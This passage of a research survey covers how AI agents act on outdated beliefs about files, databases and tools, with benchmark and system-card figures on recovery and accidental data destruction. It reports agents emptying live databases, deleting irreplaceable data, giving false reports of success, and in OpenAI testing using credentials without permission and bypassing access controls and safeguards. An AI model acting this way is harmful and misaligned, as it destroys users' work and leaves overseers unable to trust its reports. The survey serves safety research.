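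Kadu and colleagues warn against ranking models from these results. The tasks and set-ups differed, and Gemini received its screenshots through a different channel from the Claude models. They stopped counting Sonnet 5's clinic runs at a preset deadline, when only 21 of 51 were complete, so the clinic figures cover a single model. The samples are small, and all runs took place in a simulated office. The harness gave the models only a short memo and their recent actions at each step, so a harness that kept a fuller record might produce different results.

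### Ability and habit

The clinic results depend on an agent's ability to find the truth, which includes opening the right page and understanding it, and separately on its habit of checking when nobody has said that anything changed. Most tests of search and tool use measure the ability, because the agent knows from the question what to find.

*BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests agents with direct and indirect questions about the same event. A direct question asks about the changed fact itself, such as whether the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March 2026, is alive. An indirect question depends on that fact without mentioning it. For example, a user wants to invite a few veteran British computer scientists to write a foreword for a book. An agent that recommends Hoare has relied on outdated knowledge.

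An agent might also leave Hoare out by chance. To rule this out, the researchers asked each indirect question three times with search switched off, and kept it only if the model recommended the person every time. All the events happened after the models' training data ended. If a model then left the person out with search switched on, it had very probably discovered the change.

The researchers tested each of eight models on up to 200 deaths and up to 200 departures from public office. At high reasoning effort, nearly every model answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. The models were much less accurate on the indirect questions. With the developers' own search tools, the median gap in accuracy between the two kinds of question was 40.5 percentage points for deaths at low effort and 27.5 at high effort. For departures from office, it was 18.7 points at low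 effort and 15.0 at high.

Higher reasoning effort helped almost entirely by making the models search. When the models used the same search tool, going from low to high effort raised accuracy on the indirect questions about deaths by 28.1 points on average and reduced failures in which the model made no relevant search by 28.9 points. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. GPT-5.4 improved from 35.5% to 94.5%, while Kimi K2.6 stayed at 78.5%.

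Claude Opus 4.7 is a strong model, but it searched less reliably than the others. With the common search tool, it made no searches on 23% of the indirect questions about deaths, even at high effort. No other model exceeded 8%. When it made at least two searches, it was right 78% of the time, close to the typical result for the other models. It had been instructed to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive, so a general reminder was as unreliable here as in the clinic task.

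BlindToChange tests outdated knowledge of the world, not of a system that the agent is altering. The old facts come from training, and nothing changes during the run. An agent working on a live system has the old value in its own record, where it may look current, and the agent's own actions can make that value outdated. The results are therefore good evidence that an agent can have an ability without habitually using it, but they don't show how often an agent would miss a changed file or database setting.

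In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) found the same pattern with files that changed during a run. An agent had to answer questions from documents in a folder. Some documents contained an altered fact, which the researchers corrected as soon as the agent had read it. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of 40 questions correctly with no help, 26 with an alert that the file had changed, and 36 when it had to view the exact edits before answering. It answered all 40 correctly when the harness updated or removed outdated text in the agent's record.

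The records of another model, GLM 5.2, show why the alert did so little. The agent reopened a file after an alert in only 18 of the 40 tasks. It got 17 of those right, but only 6 of the other 22. The agent chose when to re-read, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and some alerts came only when it was already trying to answer. Still, the agent was nearly always able to answer correctly after re-reading.

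Updating the record automatically makes the habit less important, but only for changes that the harness can detect. Liu and colleagues' prototype detects only edits made through one tool. It also doesn't update the agent's plans and summaries, even if the agent based them on the old text.

### When another look is worth the cost

An agent can't re-check everything before every action, so a good habit has to be selective. One way to think about this is to suppose that a value changes at random, on average λ times an hour. The chance that an observation is out of date after a hours is then

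P(outdated) = 1 − e^(−λa)

Another look pays for itself when this probability, multiplied by the cost of acting on an outdated value, exceeds the cost of looking.

Suppose a setting changes once every 200 hours on average. An observation of it has about a 0.08% chance of being out of date after ten minutes and about a 4.9% chance after ten hours. If relying on an outdated observation would waste 1,000 steps of work, the expected loss is 0.8 steps after ten minutes and 49 steps after ten hours, so a one-step check is not quite worthwhile after ten minutes but clearly worthwhile after ten hours. If the error would instead destroy a database that takes the equivalent of 100,000 steps to rebuild, the expected loss is 83 steps even after ten minutes.

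The example supports the critics' point about long runs, because an agent's observations get older as the run goes on. It also shows why an agent should check the environment again before an irreversible action, even if it checked recently.

To apply such a rule, an agent needs some sense of how much time has passed. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often ignore the time between messages when deciding whether to call a tool again. Some of the resulting errors were unnecessary repeats of calls whose results were still good.

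Agents seem to consider how often things change. In BlindToChange, agents checked whether someone still held an office more often than whether someone was still alive, probably because office-holders change routinely. Deaths are rare, but a death makes a recommendation to invite that person useless, so Phukan and colleagues advise weighing how likely a fact is to have changed together with how much depends on it. They also note that an agent can check only the assumptions it thinks of. An agent can recommend inviting a speaker without ever stating that the speaker is alive, and its command to empty a database may not name the database it will reach.

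### Which of the two grows with capability

Leading models already have nearly all the ability they need to notice a change when the new value is on a page they can open. Most further progress there would have to come from models checking the page more often. They seem to be improving at this, but models of similar strength vary a lot in how often they check. Models still have limited ability to infer a change from the results of their actions.

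*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice unannounced changes. It gives 28 commands meaningless names, so an agent has to learn what each one does by trying it. In one version, seven of the names switch functions between tasks without notice. The researchers count how often an agent calls a command by a name that no longer works.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 2.38 such calls per task, its successor Sonnet 5 made 2.33, and Gemini 3.5 Flash made 0.93. A low count is good only if the agent also finishes the work. GPT-5.4 Mini made 0.02 of these calls per task, but it gave up early in all 20 of its runs and completed none of them.

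Some of these calls are unavoidable, because an agent can only find out that a command's name has changed by calling it. Each task needs four commands and a quarter of the names change, so on average one of the four has a new name. An agent that had learned all the names and reacted to each change at once would make roughly one outdated call per task. Gemini 3.5 Flash was close to that level, while both Claude models kept using old names for longer.

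Sonnet 5 nevertheless completed all 20 runs with changing names, compared with 7 of 20 for Sonnet 4.5. It recovered more by continuing to try commands than by deducing what had changed. At high reasoning effort, it used about 37 actions on each task after the first, compared with 16 when the names stayed fixed. Toh and colleagues calculate that tracing where each moved command had gone would add only about four actions per task on average, but more reasoning did not make Sonnet 5 more likely to trace them.

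This supports the optimists on task completion, but not necessarily on accidents, because the hidden commands in this test only return information, so a wrong call does no harm. On a live system, an agent that learns about a change by running a command may already have done damage by running it.

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, asked agents directly what they believed before and after a change. The agent handles a series of cases in a field such as finance or healthcare and chooses one of four responses to each. A hidden rule determines which facts about a case matter, and the agent can test invented cases to work out the rule. Partway through, one of the relevant facts stops mattering, another takes its place, and a third starts to have the opposite effect.

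The researchers asked for the agent's assessment of the rule just before the change and again at the end. In 36.3% of the episodes they could compare, the two assessments were identical even though the rule had changed. The share was 65.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 54.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. These agents' scores dropped, which was a clear sign that something was wrong. Across the six models that had learned enough for their performance to fall, it fell by an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change.

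Stronger models were generally better at identifying what had changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 64 and GPT-6 Sol 48, while GPT-6 Luna scored 10 and Llama 3.1 8B 6. The scores partly reflect how well each model had learned the original rule, since a model that never learned it can hardly identify a change in it.

Requiring agents to run a minimum number of tests raised the average from 34 to 54 per episode, but performance fell by 2 points. Wang, Lai and colleagues suspect that the agents chose uninformative tests, but did not measure this directly. The Gemini CLI agent had a similar problem when it checked the folder that would be empty whether or not the files had survived.

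Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of recent models in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*. They gave 20 models series of 16 to 32 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as a ticket office and a file system. The agents could save notes for later tasks. At 26 points across the applications, a location, rule or permission changed without notice. The table shows results for seven of the models. The second column of figures covers only the first task affected by each change, and the last column shows how many of the necessary corrections were in the agent's notes after that task.

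| Model | Average task score | Score on first affected task | Corrections recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 12.4 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.2 | 30.3 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.5 | 38.2 | 29.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74.0 | 39.1 | 24.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.5 | 42.1 | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.0 | 46.8 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81.1 | 50.4 | 37.6% |

The OpenAI models improved on all three measures between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, which supports the view that more capable models adapt better to changes. But Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, recorded almost as many corrections as Astra despite a much lower average score. The four strongest models in the table still scored 28 to 35 points lower on the first task affected by a change than on tasks overall. Part of that gap may come from differences between the tasks, since those that followed a change were not matched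 to the others.

Notes are also an imperfect measure of noticing. An agent may discover a change but finish the task without recording it, or it may not encounter every part of the change in the first task. When an agent's notes had been right before a change, they contained 21% of the new information after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. By then, the agents had usually had several chances to encounter the change, so much of this improvement probably came from failed actions and new results rather than deliberate re-checks.

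A strong agent can also cope with a change without identifying it. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents several tools for the same job and silently changed which ones were reliable. Less capable models often left out the reliable tools, while leading models kept using them alongside the others. This requires extra calls but makes the agent less dependent on a single belief about which tools are reliable. It would be a poor strategy for deletions, where one wrong call is enough to cause harm.

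Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found in *When Successful Strategies Fail* that agents working in a command line often came across evidence of a change but failed to work out its cause.

### When the outdated value controls a deletion

*When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed* (Rapoport, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, with nobody there to approve actions. Apart from developers' own checks, such as OpenAI's test for overwritten data, this is the experiment that most closely resembles a destructive accident. Rapoport works for Backslash Security, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells software for controlling AI agents.

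The agent first read a configuration file stating that a cleanup script would empty the test database. A routine switch to another version of the project then made the script point to the live database. When Rapoport asked for the cleanup as part of a list of chores, Sonnet 5 emptied the live database in 10 of 12 runs and Opus 5 in 5 of 12. In its other seven runs, Opus 5 read the configuration again and stopped. Neither model touched the live database when the configuration had stayed the same. Both databases were small text files, and Opus 5 used saved copies to restore the ones it had emptied. A real database might not have such copies.

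Opus 5 re-checked less carefully when it was writing files. It copied an outdated access key into a script in all 12 runs and an outdated setting that switched off user login in 10 of 12. Claude Code stops an agent from overwriting a file that has changed since the agent last read it, but that safeguard did not apply in these runs because the agent copied the old value into a different file.

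## Whether agents correct a wrong belief before acting on it

A false belief does no harm if the agent corrects it before acting on it. In most of the failed runs that researchers have read step by step, the agent had evidence against its belief well before the run ended and carried on anyway. Newer models seem to recover more often, but few studies compare them with older ones.

### From the first error to the failure

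In November 2026, Wang, Wen and colleagues published an analysis of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, in which several language models with different roles share a task. Most of the tasks were research questions. For each run, the researchers recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, any evidence against it, and any response to it.

Half of the errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. About 42% of the errors were wrong decisions despite adequate information, and 26% were made-up information, such as the result of a lookup that no agent had performed. Another 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped.

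In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 of those runs and failed to act on it in 60 (88%). In 19 of the 60, they acknowledged the evidence but continued unchanged, and in the other 41 they never mentioned it. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 runs, the evidence was there before the error, so reading the record more carefully might have prevented the error.

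An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was some response, usually a retry or a new plan, in 34. None of these responses fully removed the wrong state, though four removed part of it. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the belief behind it, and the same problem recurred in another form.

The finding that no response worked is weaker than it sounds, because the sample contains only failed runs. A run in which the agent fully corrected its error would probably have succeeded and been left out. This selection also inflates the share of runs in which agents ignored the evidence.

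The study has other limits. Claude did all the annotation, and no person checked even a sample of its work, although the starting points it marked fell within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the 88 runs that had one. The runs come from older systems, and in about 16 runs a content filter cut off the coordinating model, so the agents had no chance to correct anything. Almost no runs touched a shared system, so the study shows how errors persist but provides little evidence about the damage they cause.

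### How long an error stays hidden

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 command-line coding runs, of which 1,184 failed. The runs came from seven models, most of them from 2025, working on 89 TerminalBench tasks in three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The decisive error, which eventually caused the run to fail, came at step 7 in the median case. By step 12 the run had reached "lock-in", after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble appeared around step 16.

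In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command that should have found the repository and moved into it. The command left the agent where it was and printed nothing, and the agent took the lack of output as a sign of success. It then wrote every page in the wrong folder. The first evidence of the mistake came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

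Lock-in describes what the agents did, even if they could have done otherwise. GPT-5 could presumably have copied the finished pages into the repository at step 23. But once an agent has deleted something without a backup, it cannot undo the deletion.

Many of these failures began with a false belief about the system. False premises were the largest single cause, at 30.7%. Misread output, ignored signals and acting before checking bring the total to about 43%, but the share of errors about the environment's state is probably somewhat lower, because some of the false premises were about the task. Missing knowledge or skill accounted for 33%.

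Agents sometimes acted on a wrong belief when the output on the screen already contradicted it. An agent running Gemini tried to create a folder and, if that succeeded, add a user group with `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights. It got an error that `sudo` did not exist. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and built it elsewhere. But the second command could only have run if the first had succeeded, so the error showed that the folder already existed.

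Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, at 74% and 72%. The agent responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed runs. This suggests that responding matters a great deal, but the comparison exaggerates the effect because the agent in a failed run can respond in time only before lock-in, and the first signal often comes later than that. Errors were common even in successful runs, and the agent recovered from at least one in 71% of them.

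Most failed runs (82%) continued for some time after lock-in. Repairing the wrong problem took up 39% of the wasted steps, more than any other habit. In 26% of failed runs, the agent presented false evidence of success, usually after it could no longer succeed, so a user who relies on the final report may find out about the error late.

### Noticing depends on feedback

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues analysed 2,518 agent runs in software repair, command-line work and science. After their first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs and never noticed the mistake in 38.5%. When the mistake caused no visible failure, they noticed it in about one run in seven.

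The results varied widely by type of work. In software repair, the agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved 72% of the tasks because failing tests showed them what to fix. In command-line work, they usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of the tasks. This fits the EdgeBench result that agents with a reliable judge can learn from their failures.

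The recovery rates probably understate how often agents fix small slips, because Rahman and colleagues counted a step as a mistake only if it led away from every path to a solution, and counted a recovery only if the agent finished the task. They describe these findings as directional. Some of their command-line runs come from a public collection that Zhao and colleagues also used, so the two studies are not independent.

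Agents can make mistakes that do permanent harm even when they solve the task. The researchers found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% the agent acknowledged no risk. One agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The test still scored the run as solved. Between 3 and 14 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two AI judges is right.

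Having another model monitor the run is not yet a dependable safeguard. Zhao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether runs in progress had passed lock-in. It detected at most 28.8% of those that had, and flagged fewer than one in ten failures beforehand. Reading finished runs is easier, but the best of six leading models still found the first mistake in under a third of the software and command-line runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model that did better. They used it to pick the best of several finished attempts, which raised success on TerminalBench 2.0 from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method is safe only if each attempt runs on its own copy of the system, because a rejected attempt may already have deleted something.

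### Belief inertia

Agents sometimes ignore what they have just observed. For example, an agent sees a knife on a countertop and then goes looking for a knife. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) traced this in *Seeing Isn't Believing* to what they call belief inertia, in which an agent keeps the belief it formed when it chose its action, whatever the action's result.

They collected 100 such cases from agents trained on ALFWorld's simulated household tasks. To find out what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question to its record, such as whether the key is in the box, and compared the scores that the model gave to the two answers:

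β = [ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, q) − ℓ_no(∅, q)]

Here ℓ is the model's score for an answer, h is the record and q is the question. The second bracket is the same difference with an empty record, and subtracting it removes any general leaning towards one answer. The researchers reversed the sign when the true answer was no, so a positive value always meant a correct belief.

Before the action, the value was near zero, so the agent had no firm opinion. After the action but before its result, the agent held a strong but wrong belief about what had happened. The result raised the value only slightly and left it below zero. In Bayesian terms, the agent had updated on the effect it expected from its action and then given almost no weight to what it saw.

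When the researchers added a description of the true state to the record, the agents' beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded much more often, so they had the skill to continue once they had the right facts.

The researchers selected cases in which an agent had ignored evidence, so the experiment explains how this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Leading models may also weigh observations better than these trained agents. But according to Gupta, the agent in the Gemini accident held on to its expectation in the same way.

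### Whether newer models recover more often

The studies above pool models or compare models of similar age, so they show a mechanism but not a trend across model generations. *When to Intervene?* provides the most direct comparison across generations, tracking errors on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors without help, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about seven months later, recovered from 65.9%. Kimi K2.5 recovered from 60.9%. Agents usually recognised an error within about one step, and the median recovery took two steps.

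On these figures, the share of errors left uncorrected fell from 54% to 34%. If the error rate per step stayed the same, runs could be 1.6 times longer with no more uncorrected errors per run. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 3.4-fold in seven, so the error rate per step would also have had to halve to keep uncorrected errors per run from rising over runs of that length. The models also made different errors, some of which may have been easier to correct.

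*SecondChance* (2026) uses a harder test, in which models must recover from an error already made in the run. They continue from 129 such points, with and without a repair plan. Without a plan, no model recovered completely in more than 21% of its runs in any of three environments. With a plan, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 34% on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench.

If the model ran once from each of the 38 τ²-bench starting points, that 34% would mean it recovered completely in 13 runs. All the models together recovered completely in 17 of 455 attempts, so the others would account for only 4 of those recoveries.

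Among the open-weight models, two newer, smaller ones, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, made more complete recoveries with a plan than three older, larger ones, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that a model's generation mattered more than its size, although the two groups also differ in other ways.

Completing the task did not reliably mean that the agent had corrected its error. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, 40 of the 84 runs that succeeded after an error left that error in place. Models could therefore get much better at finishing tasks without improving as much at fixing their mistakes.

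### Writing beliefs down and checking them

One remedy is to have the agent write down what it believes and check this against the evidence. In Progression of States, a system Luo and colleagues built, the agent keeps a structured description of the relevant objects, their conditions and their relationships. It also lists what it still has to find out and what it still has to achieve.

After each action, the agent drafts an update. A second call to the same model checks the draft for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims that conflict with the observations. The agent then revises the draft before choosing its next action. The system also detects when a run has stopped making progress, and requires the agent to break out of a loop if it is stuck in one or gather new evidence if it lacks information.

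Checking beliefs for consistency matters more than writing them down. On LOCA-Bench, a test of long tasks, the full system, which does both, beat an agent with only its raw record by 5 to 13 percentage points, depending on the model. Without the consistency check, the advantage disappeared for two of the three models and shrank to one point for the third. Writing down a false belief without testing it may only make the belief easier to reuse.

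The system used about five times as many tokens as the simple agent on a set of fault-diagnosis problems. Its checker also uses only evidence already in the record. It can detect a belief that contradicts an observation, but it can't detect that the observation is outdated without a new one.

Wang, Leong and colleagues designed a simpler routine to counter belief inertia. The agent states what it expected from its last action, compares this with the result, and updates its written belief. With DeepSeek V3.2, the routine raised the score of an agent that otherwise acted without reasoning by 4.3 to 8.0 points, but it added only 0.7 to 3.1 points for an agent that already reasoned before each action. Small models trained to use the routine gained up to 31.6 points. In the researchers' formula, the agent already has the new observation when it writes its expectation, so the result may influence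 the prediction more than they intended.

### Checks before an action

Checking the state of the environment again just before a risky action should take less work than tracking it continuously, because few actions are risky. The experiments on changed values support re-checking at that point, since agents usually did much better when they saw the current value just before acting. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that re-checking beliefs against the environment would have addressed the error in 41 of their 95 failed runs, but they did not test this by rerunning any of them.

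Reviewing an agent's actions can lower its success rate if the review adds no new evidence. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a small safety model that approved or blocked every action before an agent carried it out. The safety model saw the task, the recent record and some automatic information about the command, but it did not inspect the system. With this review, GPT-5.4's success rate on a set of engineering tasks fell from 62.2% to 34.1%, while GPT-5.4 mini's hardly changed. A stronger reviewer might have blocked fewer useful actions, but it would still have lacked facts that were missing from the record.

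### Going back to an earlier point

Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error, a standard remedy when ordinary software fails, would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agents would have restarted with the same fault and probably failed again. For instance, some manager agents gave their teams a garbled version of the task, and an unchanged restart does nothing to make the manager write a better one. In the remaining four runs, the error had spread to shared state, which restoring the agents' own state does not change.

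The agent therefore needs to take something back with it. AgentRewind saves the agent's record and its working folder before each call to the model. An agent that thinks it is stuck can choose an earlier point and write a note about what went wrong. The system restores both the record and the files, and then adds the note. Zhuang and colleagues measured how much each part contributes, using GPT-5.4 on 82 engineering tasks:

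| What the agent gets when it goes back | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Old record, old files and a note | 87.8% |
| Old files and a note, but the current record | 65.9% |
| Old record and old files, but no note | 51.2% |
| Old record and a note, but the current files | 43.9% |
| No option to go back | 62.2% |

Restoring the record without the files was worse than not going back at all. The agent then works from a record that describes the files as they used to be, while the effects of its later actions remain, so going back itself creates errors about the state of the environment. Going back without a note was also worse than carrying on. The models ran on a setting that always favours the most likely output, so an agent in the same situation with the same information would tend to make the same choice again.

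In one task, GPT-5.4 mini had to catalogue a set of astronomy files without changing six that were deliberately damaged. It ran the cataloguing program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the damaged files with valid ones. When it had no way to go back, it made new damaged files, but their contents did not match the originals. When it could go back using AgentRewind, it returned to the point just before it ran the program, recovered the originals and chose the right mode.

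These tasks are well suited to rewinding because many involve operations that ordinary tools cannot undo, and because a judge identifies which requirement the agent has failed. On TerminalBench 2.0, the success rate rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of about four tasks out of 89.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a stuck agent may not realise it is stuck. In its system, Rollback-Induced Reflection, a reviewer checks the run when the agent asks for help and at intervals that shorten when the run looks doubtful. If the reviewer decides to go back, the system looks for the latest saved point before the obstacle existed, to keep as much good work as possible.

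It then records general facts about the environment, earlier routes and the reason for the failure in the notes. It leaves out what the agent had learned about the current state, because the rollback has made those claims false. Otherwise, an agent that remembered picking up a key would believe it still had the key after being returned to a point before it picked it up.

On ScienceWorld, a test with simulated science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 completed 67.9% of tasks with neither notes nor rollback, 70.5% with notes alone, 69.4% with rollback alone, and 76.8% with both. With both, it rolled back about once per task.

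Neither system can reverse every action. AgentRewind restores one folder, and it cannot undo a network request or a change to an outside service. If an agent empties a live database over the network or emails a customer, it can return to its earlier record, but the data is still gone and the customer still has the email. The agent therefore has to check its beliefs before it takes such actions.

### Whether the gains shrink with stronger models

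Remedies often add fewer percentage points to stronger models, but those models also have fewer failures left to prevent, so the smaller gains don't show that better models will not need remedies. The table gives failure rates with and without each remedy, with the weakest model on each test first. Without a remedy, the agent simply carries on from its full record.

| Remedy and test | Model | Failures without | Failures with | Share of failures removed |
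|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progression of States, household tasks | Qwen3.7-Plus | 37.3% | 11.2% | 70% |
| | Kimi K3 | 18.7% | 6.0% | 68% |
| | GLM-5.3 | 6.7% | 3.0% | 56% |
| Progression of States, fault diagnosis | Qwen3.7-Plus | 75.7% | 61.2% | 19% |
| | GLM-5.3 | 68.0% | 50.5% | 26% |
| | Kimi K3 | 63.1% | 48.5% | 23% |
| Rollback-Induced Reflection, average of three tests | Qwen3-14B | 60.8% | 53.0% | 13% |
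| | DeepSeek-V3 | 37.1% | 30.6% | 18% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 28.1% | 23.5% | 16% |
| AgentRewind, engineering tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | 66.3% | 48.8% | 26% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 12.2% | 68% |

On the household tasks, the gain shrank from 26 points to 4, but the remedy still removed more than half of the strongest model's failures. Elsewhere, the share of failures removed stayed about the same or grew. With AgentRewind, the stronger model benefited much more, perhaps because it was better at knowing when to go back and what to write in its note.

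A remedy that removes a steady share of failures works like a higher catch rate in the damage formula. It is still worth adding to each new model, but total damage can rise anyway if the number and length of runs grow enough. These tests all measure unfinished tasks, not destroyed data.

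## Developers' tests for accidental data destruction

OpenAI and Anthropic test their models for accidental data destruction and publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Most new models have done better than their predecessors, though GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception. Much of the improvement seems to come from training models to be careful, so it is weak evidence that they make fewer mistakes about the state of their environment.

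### OpenAI's overwrite test

OpenAI introduced its test in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). A simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead a coding agent to run commands that permanently delete work. OpenAI had noticed that its agents were more likely to attempt such deletions when they came across edits the user had made during the run. The test places a user's changes in the agent's workspace and checks whether the agent leaves them intact while doing its task.

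This is the closest thing to a published series of scores for environment-state errors that do damage. In EnvOS, an agent that missed a change booked the wrong clinic, but here it would destroy someone's work. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Model | Score published | Avoided overwriting | Avoided it and finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | November 2025 | 0.66 | |
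| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 0.75 | |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | April 2026 | 0.76 | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | April 2026 | 0.88 | |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 0.86 | |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 | |
| GPT-5.5, later version | July 2026 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

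If the scores are shares of test runs, the failure rate fell from 34% for GPT-5-Codex to 10% for GPT-5.5. It then rose from 12% for the later version of GPT-5.5 to 17% for Sol. GPT-5.5's score changed by two points between cards, so differences that small mean little.

The scores for GPT-5.5 and Sol are not directly comparable, because OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious but trained GPT-5.6 to do without them. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a prompt that tells the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Given the same instructions, Sol may be at least as careful as GPT-5.5. But going by these scores, anyone who switched from GPT-5.5 with the instructions to Sol without them would face a somewhat higher risk of accidental data destruction.

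An agent can avoid overwriting data by doing nothing, so the last column shows how often each model finished the task without damaging the user's data. Sol and GPT-5.5 were equally likely to do so. If both columns cover the same runs, Sol finished 53% of the tasks on which it did not damage the data, and GPT-5.5 finished 50%.

Terra and Luna, cheaper and smaller models from the same family as Sol, did worse on both measures. The three models presumably had similar safety training, so this is the best evidence in the series that capability itself helps.

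### Undoing the agent's own work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long run without altering the user's. This requires the agent to distinguish its own changes from the user's.

| Model | Undid its work perfectly | Preserved the user's work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
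| GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on the overwrite test but preserved the user's work in only 8% of these runs. A model can evidently learn to leave other people's edits alone during ordinary work and still destroy them when the task involves deletion. Even GPT-5.5 failed to preserve the user's work about 43% of the time.

GPT-5.5 produced perfect results nearly three times as often as GPT-5.4, but the share of runs that preserved the user's work rose by only four percentage points. Most of the gain therefore came from the agent undoing its own changes more completely. That probably required it to keep better track of those changes, although OpenAI also trained its agents directly on this kind of task.

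### GPT-6 Astra and data loss

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports data loss in simulated office work, such as email, project management and sales. The tasks contain ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and similar resources, which make it easy to act on the wrong target, but every task has a safe solution.

Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases, compared with 2.4% for both Terra and Luna and 0.0% for Astra. Sol did better than the smaller models in its family on the overwrite test, but not on this one.

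These figures come from runs without OpenAI's confirmation policy, the instructions on when the agent must stop and ask the user for approval. With the policy, which is the default for users, all four models scored 0.0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including those that cause data loss. In the "destructive action" category, that advantage appears only without the policy. OpenAI also cautions that a test without failures does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

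A second comparison uses real coding tasks from inside OpenAI. The researchers had Sol and Astra each continue every conversation from the user's last request, while another model simulated the results of their commands. Across 54,218 tasks, an automated monitor flagged 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's for serious misbehaviour. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the two models were equally prone to such misbehaviour.

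But these flags cover more than data deletion. The category includes anything a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, disabling monitoring or uploading private files. OpenAI describes four of Astra's flagged cases, none of which involved deleting data. In these, the agent used a credential without permission, weakened a deployment safeguard, bypassed access controls and gave an automated helper too many permissions.

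Sol had itself done worse than GPT-5.5 on this kind of test. OpenAI found that it engaged in serious misbehaviour more often, and suspected that this was partly because it was more persistent at high reasoning effort. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), an article about the safeguards in OpenAI's coding agent, gives destructive behaviour rates of 0.003% for GPT-5.5 and 0.019% for Sol, taken from an earlier version of the GPT-5.6 card. Both rates are low, but Sol's is about six times GPT-5.5's, even though Sol was more capable overall.

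### Anthropic's destructive-action tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two tests. In the first, the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. It is under time pressure and cannot ask anyone for help. Another model simulates the system, so nothing real is at risk.

The model can fail by doing something destructive that nobody authorised, or by giving up without looking properly for a safe solution. To pass, it has to investigate the problem and then act prudently.

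*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, gives failure rates of 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the 0.8% consists of 0.3% of cases in which Mythos Preview acted destructively and 0.5% in which it gave up too easily. The older figures presumably combine both kinds of failure too. Mythos Preview did better than its predecessors on both, but the fall from 25.0% to 0.8% does not show how much less often it acts destructively.

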